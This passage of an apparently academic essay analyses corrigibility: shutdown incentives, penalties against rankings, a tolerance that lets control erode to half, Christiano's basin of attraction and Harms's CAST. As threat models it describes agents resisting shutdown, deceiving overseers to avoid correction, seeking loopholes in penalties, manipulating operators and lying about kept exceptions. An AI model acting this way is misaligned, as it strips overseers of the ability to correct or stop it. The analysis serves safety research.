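The tampering part of this result holds only for an agent that counts the replaced rewards as real, like the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. An agent that judged the future by its present goal would see no gain in tampering, but it could still gain by avoiding a shutdown, because it would earn nothing afterward.

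Designers can answer the fourth premise by limiting what the agent could gain. If dropping the stop check can never bring more than 1,000 jobs and losing the channel counts as minus 3,000, the trade is never worthwhile. This works for a single task with a known maximum. But an agent that expects to run for years gains from a faster program repeatedly, and the total can exceed any penalty the designers set in advance for one task. This problem also limits Nayebi's guarantee for many steps, which holds only for agents that give very little weight to the future.

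Thorstad raises a different objection, that staying in operation may help one of an agent's goals without helping the whole set, which may include respect for human preferences. An agent that cares enough about what its operators want may never find it worthwhile to cut them off. That is possible, but it requires the agent to give those preferences enough weight and every later version to give them as much. Guaranteeing both is a harder problem than preserving a stop check.

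The fourth premise is thus strongest for agents that plan far ahead and modify themselves often. Designers of such agents have good reason to prefer a rule that the agent may not trade off against its other goals. The rule can still allow operators to authorise a replacement channel.

### Penalties, rankings and the search for loopholes

Programmers could impose the rule through a penalty that lowers the agent's score for any action that damages the channel. Soares and colleagues object that a penalty doesn't remove the agent's motive to damage it. Suppose an agent has goal $U$ and knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, $U^*$. They will correct it if they find out, so it gains by making them believe that $U$ and $U^*$ are the same. If they add a penalty for deception, the agent has reason to look for ways to influence their beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception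 doesn't cover. For example, it might show them true test results, but only from cases where both goals lead to the same action. Soares and colleagues think the programmers have already made a mistake if the agent runs such a search, even if they expect the search to fail.

Hudson notes that a more burdensome penalty also makes loopholes more valuable. Suppose an agent can finish 1,000 jobs with the help of a program that operators can't correct, but only 400 alone. If a penalty on creating such programs makes the agent work alone, it would put up to 600 jobs' worth of effort into finding a helper that does the same work but whose creation isn't on the list of penalised actions.

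Nayebi's design ranks switch access above the task instead of weighing the two against each other. As long as the ranking holds, no amount of finished work makes up for a measured loss of access. This directly addresses the fourth premise, because the agent can't trade measured access for work. It does less to close loopholes, because the agent still looks for the action that gets the most work done among those that leave measured access unchanged, and some of those actions may damage the channel in ways the measure doesn't detect.

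Nayebi relies on several overlapping measures to close such gaps. For example, a true but misleading statement passes the truthfulness objective, but he expects the caution objective to block it if it leads towards something irreversible. He also considers an agent that proposes a faulty sensor, which might make damage look like normal operation. The agent can't use the sensor to improve its score by changing the standard of comparison, because that standard is what would happen if the agent did nothing. Monitors that the agent doesn't control could estimate this standard, and a person has to approve every action.

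A loophole would have to get past all of these, which is much harder than getting past one penalty. Soares and colleagues could still reply that limits that look very solid to designers may not hold against a system smarter than they are. Ranking the objectives stops the agent from openly trading the channel away, but it doesn't stop the agent from looking for actions that cut the channel and that the measure doesn't penalize. Hudson's free option to refuse removes the gain from avoiding updates, so it comes closer to what Soares and colleagues wanted, a system with no reason to resist. But an agent with that design may still drop the channel to save time. Since a constraint and the removal of the incentive protect against different failures, neither makes the other unnecessary.

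Designers also have to decide how much the constraint should demand. The LessWrong wiki's article on corrigibility distinguishes an agent that doesn't interfere with correction from one that actively helps, for example by rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button or preferring not to modify itself in ways that could make it incorrigible. The article leaves active help out of the basic definition because people might not want an AI helping with attempts to shut it down. An agent with a duty to protect its button might guard it and stop a technician who had come to replace it. A rule against damaging the button is safer in that respect, but the agent may then not repair a broken one.

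### Paralysis or gradual loss

An absolute constraint, under which any risk to the channel outranks all useful work, would make the agent safe but almost useless. Almost every rewrite carries some risk. If a faster program has a one in a billion chance of breaking the stop check and the old program has none, the agent keeps the old one, whatever the gain. The constraint could also rule out ordinary work, since each job puts some strain on the server that has to receive the stop message.

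Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many steps comes close to this. It includes a "control meter", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much control people have lost:

$$L_{t+1} = \min\{1,\; L_t + \eta(a_t) + \xi_t\}$$

Here $L_t$ is the loss so far, $\eta(a_t)$ is the risk the designers assign to the agent's action, and $\xi_t$ is random noise with mean zero. A corrigible agent may not take any action that raises the expected loss above what it would be if the agent did nothing. If doing nothing has zero risk, this rule forbids any action with a positive risk, even a risk of one billionth.

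The obvious remedy is a small tolerance. Suppose each change may reduce the reliability of the channel by up to 0.001, compared with what it would be if the agent did nothing at that step. The first change takes reliability from 1.000 to 0.999. For the second, doing nothing would leave it at 0.999, so the agent may lower it to 0.998. After $n$ changes that each use the full allowance, reliability is

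$$1 - 0.001\,n$$

After 500 changes, the operators' message gets through only half the time, and the agent hasn't incurred a single penalty. This illustrative calculation doesn't come from Nayebi's paper. The loss accumulates without penalty because each change is measured against a fresh baseline that already includes all the earlier damage.

Nayebi proposes an optional tolerance for the caution objective, which averages the changes in a range of measures, but none for the switch-access objective. If the caution objective averaged ten measures and one of them was whether the switch works, a tolerance of 0.001 would let the switch lose 0.01 of its reliability in a single step, as long as the other nine didn't change. The agent would still lose points for that under the switch-access objective. To avoid paralysis, designers would have to relax that objective too, and they would then face the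 gradual loss.

The control meter might seem to solve this, since it adds up losses over time. But Nayebi uses it only in a proof, and it doesn't affect the agent's reward. The guarantee that he derives from it is also very weak. As long as the agent commits no violation, the chance that the meter ever rises above a level $\lambda$ in $T$ steps is at most

$$e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$$

For half of all control over 500 steps, this gives a limit of 99.98%, which rules out almost nothing. The proof also assumes that the meter doesn't rise on average. Under the formula above, ignoring the cap at 1, this is true only if every action has zero risk.

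A better remedy is to measure the total loss against a fixed baseline. Designers could limit the agent to a total loss of 0.01, measured from the last version the operators approved. It could then make ten changes that each lose 0.001, or a thousand that each lose 0.00001, before it had to stop and ask. The operators could repair the channel, approve a new baseline, or refuse.

This avoids both problems in principle, but it requires measuring how often the channel fails. Distinguishing a channel that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails twice takes about 18,500 trials of each version, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can easily run that many trials when each one means writing a word to a file, but nobody can run that many orderly shutdowns of an electricity network. The baseline also has to be a version that the operators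 approved, not simply the first one. Otherwise the agent might treat their decision to retire an old button as damage and try to reverse it.

### Who controls the people at the other end

A fixed constraint protects the channel for whoever controls it. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the complaint that AI safety researchers can't be satisfied, because they call a model dangerous if it resists attempts to give it bad values and can say that anybody could turn it evil if it doesn't. The post first answers that researchers have argued for almost a decade that AIs shouldn't fight human attempts to change their values, but concedes that this wins the point without convincing anyone.

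A model with mistaken values will judge a good correction by those values and may classify it as an attempt at corruption. If the model resists whatever it classifies as corruption, it will resist some of the corrections it most needs. Designers can reduce this danger by checking who sent a message instead of relying on the model to judge the message's purpose. For example, an agent that rejects unsigned commands can turn away a thief without judging what the thief intends.

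Signatures don't help against operators who misuse their position, or against an agent that manipulates the operators. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* argues that a very capable AI that must obey its principal, and understands the principal's psychology well, has reason to get what it wants by shaping the principal's wishes. This assumes that the AI wants something besides obeying. If it does, the constraint shifts its efforts from the channel to the people who use the channel, as in Holtman's car factory, where the agent left the button alone and lobbied the public instead.

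Shared control is a problem even when everyone is honest. A reader of an essay on corrigibility by Paul Christiano asked about an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. Neither party can have the power to correct the AI, because that party could then cancel its own obligations. A reply suggested that a judiciary could hold the channel, but conceded that somebody would have to create it. A constraint that preserves "the operators' control" assumes that people have already settled who the operators are.

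The companies that train models have to take a position on this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. It counts a global takeover among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether by AIs or by a group of people using AI, including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself. A model that took this seriously couldn't accept every instruction from its developer without question.

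A model can refuse an instruction, such as one to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, and still leave its developer able to shut it down, inspect it or retrain it. A constraint to preserve the channel requires only that the developer keep those abilities. The hard case is an operator who retrains the model so that it will help with the takeover. Preserving the channel then means allowing the misuse, and the only protection left is human checks, such as a rule that no one person can authorise retraining.

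A principle in such a document is also not an invariant. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and Askell and colleagues expect it to shape Claude's behaviour directly. The announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, warns that training is difficult and that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document's ideals. Even if a developer ranks human oversight highly on paper, the model learns that ranking as a disposition, which further training can weaken. The list of contributors includes several Claude models, so earlier versions have already helped write the principles that shape later ones.

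*Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, a critique from March 2026, says that researchers first saw corrigibility as desirable but unnatural, because they expected a rational agent to protect its preferences. On that view, specifying corrigibility requires theoretical progress that nobody has yet made, and describing it in ordinary language is not enough.

### Shutdown only when it matters

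Thorstad questions whether an AI should always accept shutdown. Different behaviour may be right in different circumstances, so he restates the problem for a specified set of circumstances, $C$. In $C$, the agent should shut down when asked and shouldn't try to prevent the request. Otherwise it should pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, $C$ covers only cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He also drops the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because an agent that is about to do terrible harm ought to encourage people to stop it.

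Thornley's version has no such restriction. As in the 2015 conditions, his agent always obeys the button and never tries to prevent or cause a press. Thornley has a theorem about why this is hard to achieve. Five of its six assumptions are fairly standard conditions on preference and planning, for example that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

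Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out a person's request to stop. His dog likes to eat disgusting things, but drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to continue but prefer to stop once a person has asked, because the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous. An agent that respects human preferences also won't be indifferent between complying and interfering after someone has asked it to stop, so the sixth assumption fails.

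The first half of this reply depends on the agent treating people as a good source of evidence. An agent can stop doing so as it learns more, which is the problem of fully updated deference. The second half depends on the agent already respecting what people want. Thorstad is right that Thornley's theorem doesn't rule out such an agent, but nothing in the reply ensures that its successors will also respect what people want.

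Restricting shutdown to certain circumstances also requires someone to decide when those circumstances hold. If the agent decides, an agent that underestimates the danger will conclude that it may ignore a justified request. If the operators decide, the agent has to obey every request they call urgent, so the restriction makes little practical difference.

Timing matters even more for self-modification. The agent with the job queue might delete its stop check when nothing worse than a late job is at stake. If the agent causes a serious problem a month later, it should then obey "stop", but the check is already gone. Thorstad's argument concerns only the duty to obey, which can depend on circumstances. A duty to remain able to obey has to hold before those circumstances arise.

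His other complaint is about cost. A "safety tax" is the performance that a system gives up for the sake of safety, and he thinks that pessimism about shutdown has led researchers to accept a high one. His example is a method by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who build on Thornley's proposal that agents should have no preference between runs of different lengths. They trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button extends the run. They wanted the agents to choose at random among the possible lengths, and scored them for this with a measure called neutrality:

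$$-\sum_{\ell} \Pr(\ell)\,\log_2 \Pr(\ell)$$

With two possible lengths, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each length half the time. A second measure, usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

Suppose the short run allows 1 coin and the long run allows 100. An ordinary agent always extends the run and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects every coin available in each run. Designers can make the gap as large as they like by adding coins to the long run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness in their sense isn't the same as collecting the most coins.

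The example shows a real loss of usefulness, but only for one method and for tasks where the agent controls how long it runs. Operators who want a longer run can often arrange it themselves. A stop check reduces usefulness much less. The loss depends mostly on how much of the system a constraint covers, so a narrow constraint on preserving the channel could sacrifice little usefulness even where full indifference to the length of the run sacrifices a lot.

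### Corrigibility that repairs itself

The approaches so far try to guard the channel against each change. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) instead proposes an agent that repairs small errors in its own disposition. Such an agent acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, which normally include staying in control. In one version, the agent predicts how happy the overseer would be with each action. It shuts down when somebody presses the button because the overseer wants it to at that moment, not because its incentives have been balanced. This doesn't require a deep understanding of human values, since it is relatively easy to predict that people want the "off" button to work or that they don't want to hear lies.

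Most agents prefer successors that share their own preferences, including any distortions, but the corrigible agent Christiano describes prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the rough version improved. Christiano describes corrigibility as a broad "basin of attraction", meaning that an agent that starts out close to corrigible tends to become more so. If he is right, designers have to get close enough to corrigibility once, and the system then helps them get the rest of the way.

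A simple model shows how much this would help. Let $d_n$ be the error in the agent's disposition after $n$ rewrites. Each rewrite leaves a share $r$ of the old error in place and adds a new error $e$:

$$d_{n+1} = r\,d_n + e$$

With $e = 0.01$ and no repair ($r = 1$), the error reaches 1 after 100 rewrites. If each version repairs half the error it inherits ($r = 0.5$), the error never exceeds 0.02. With this kind of repair, designers can allow small losses without causing the gradual decline from 1.0 to 0.5.

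The model works only inside the basin. Suppose an agent with an error above 0.2 no longer wants to repair itself. A single rewrite that adds 0.2 then ends the repair, and the chance of such a rewrite accumulates over successive rewrites, as it did for a channel without repair. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would have this effect. He claims that designers can build agents whose likely successors stay in the basin, and can then treat failures as separate events instead of worrying about every slight disturbance. He also grants that an agent that has learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations, as any learned behaviour can.

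Some errors can remove an AI's wish to repair them. In an online debate, one participant described an AI that obeys only polite instructions. Its operators can fix this flaw by politely asking it to obey all instructions. Another participant described an AI that wrongly believes it must protect its operator's close friends. If the operator later falls out with them and tells the AI to obey without exception, the AI may keep the exception and lie about it. The first participant replied that a well-designed system would openly refuse, and that AI systems don't develop flaws spontaneously. The second answered that training improves whatever it measures, and nobody has a measure of corrigibility to train on, so corrigibility can decline while the measured quality improves. The tests of self-training models support that answer, since the models became less likely to refuse harmful requests while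 they trained on other skills.

Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, draws a stricter conclusion from the same hope. In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), he argues that training an agent to be corrigible as one of many goals is probably a bad idea, and that corrigibility should be its only goal. The agent would still do useful work, but only because its operators had asked for it. An account of an interview with Harms by Wilbin describes the agent he has in mind as one that obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways, reports whatever might be going wrong, and keeps them in control. The account also calls the strategy high-risk.

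A single goal answers the fourth premise in a way that neither a penalty nor a ranking can. The job-queue agent would have no independent interest in finishing jobs, so it would have nothing to trade the stop check for. It would also have a reason to repair a broken check, which agents built on the three designs by Holtman, Hudson and Nayebi mostly lack. But the agent would have no other goals to limit what its operators could do with it, so capture of the channel would be more dangerous than with any other design.

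Harms has since found serious faults in his own proposal, which defined the goal mathematically as increasing people's power. His formula took the expected value when people's actions express values other than their real ones, and subtracted the expected value when their actions match their real values. An agent could therefore raise its score by serving people when their actions don't match their values and ruining everything when they do. Actions usually do match values, so an agent that maximised the formula would be disastrous. Harms dropped the formula and warned readers not to trust his mathematics. The error shows how easily an exact statement of a single goal can go wrong without anyone noticing, though it doesn't refute the idea of having a single goal.

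He also came to doubt the picture of a basin, in which two agents are close together if they are almost equally corrigible. Engineers change programs and network weights, where closeness means something else. A nearly corrigible design might need an entirely new architecture to improve further, and a change that large could take the system out of the basin. Conversely, deleting two lines from a program is a very small edit, but if those lines check for "stop", the agent goes from obeying every stop message to obeying none.
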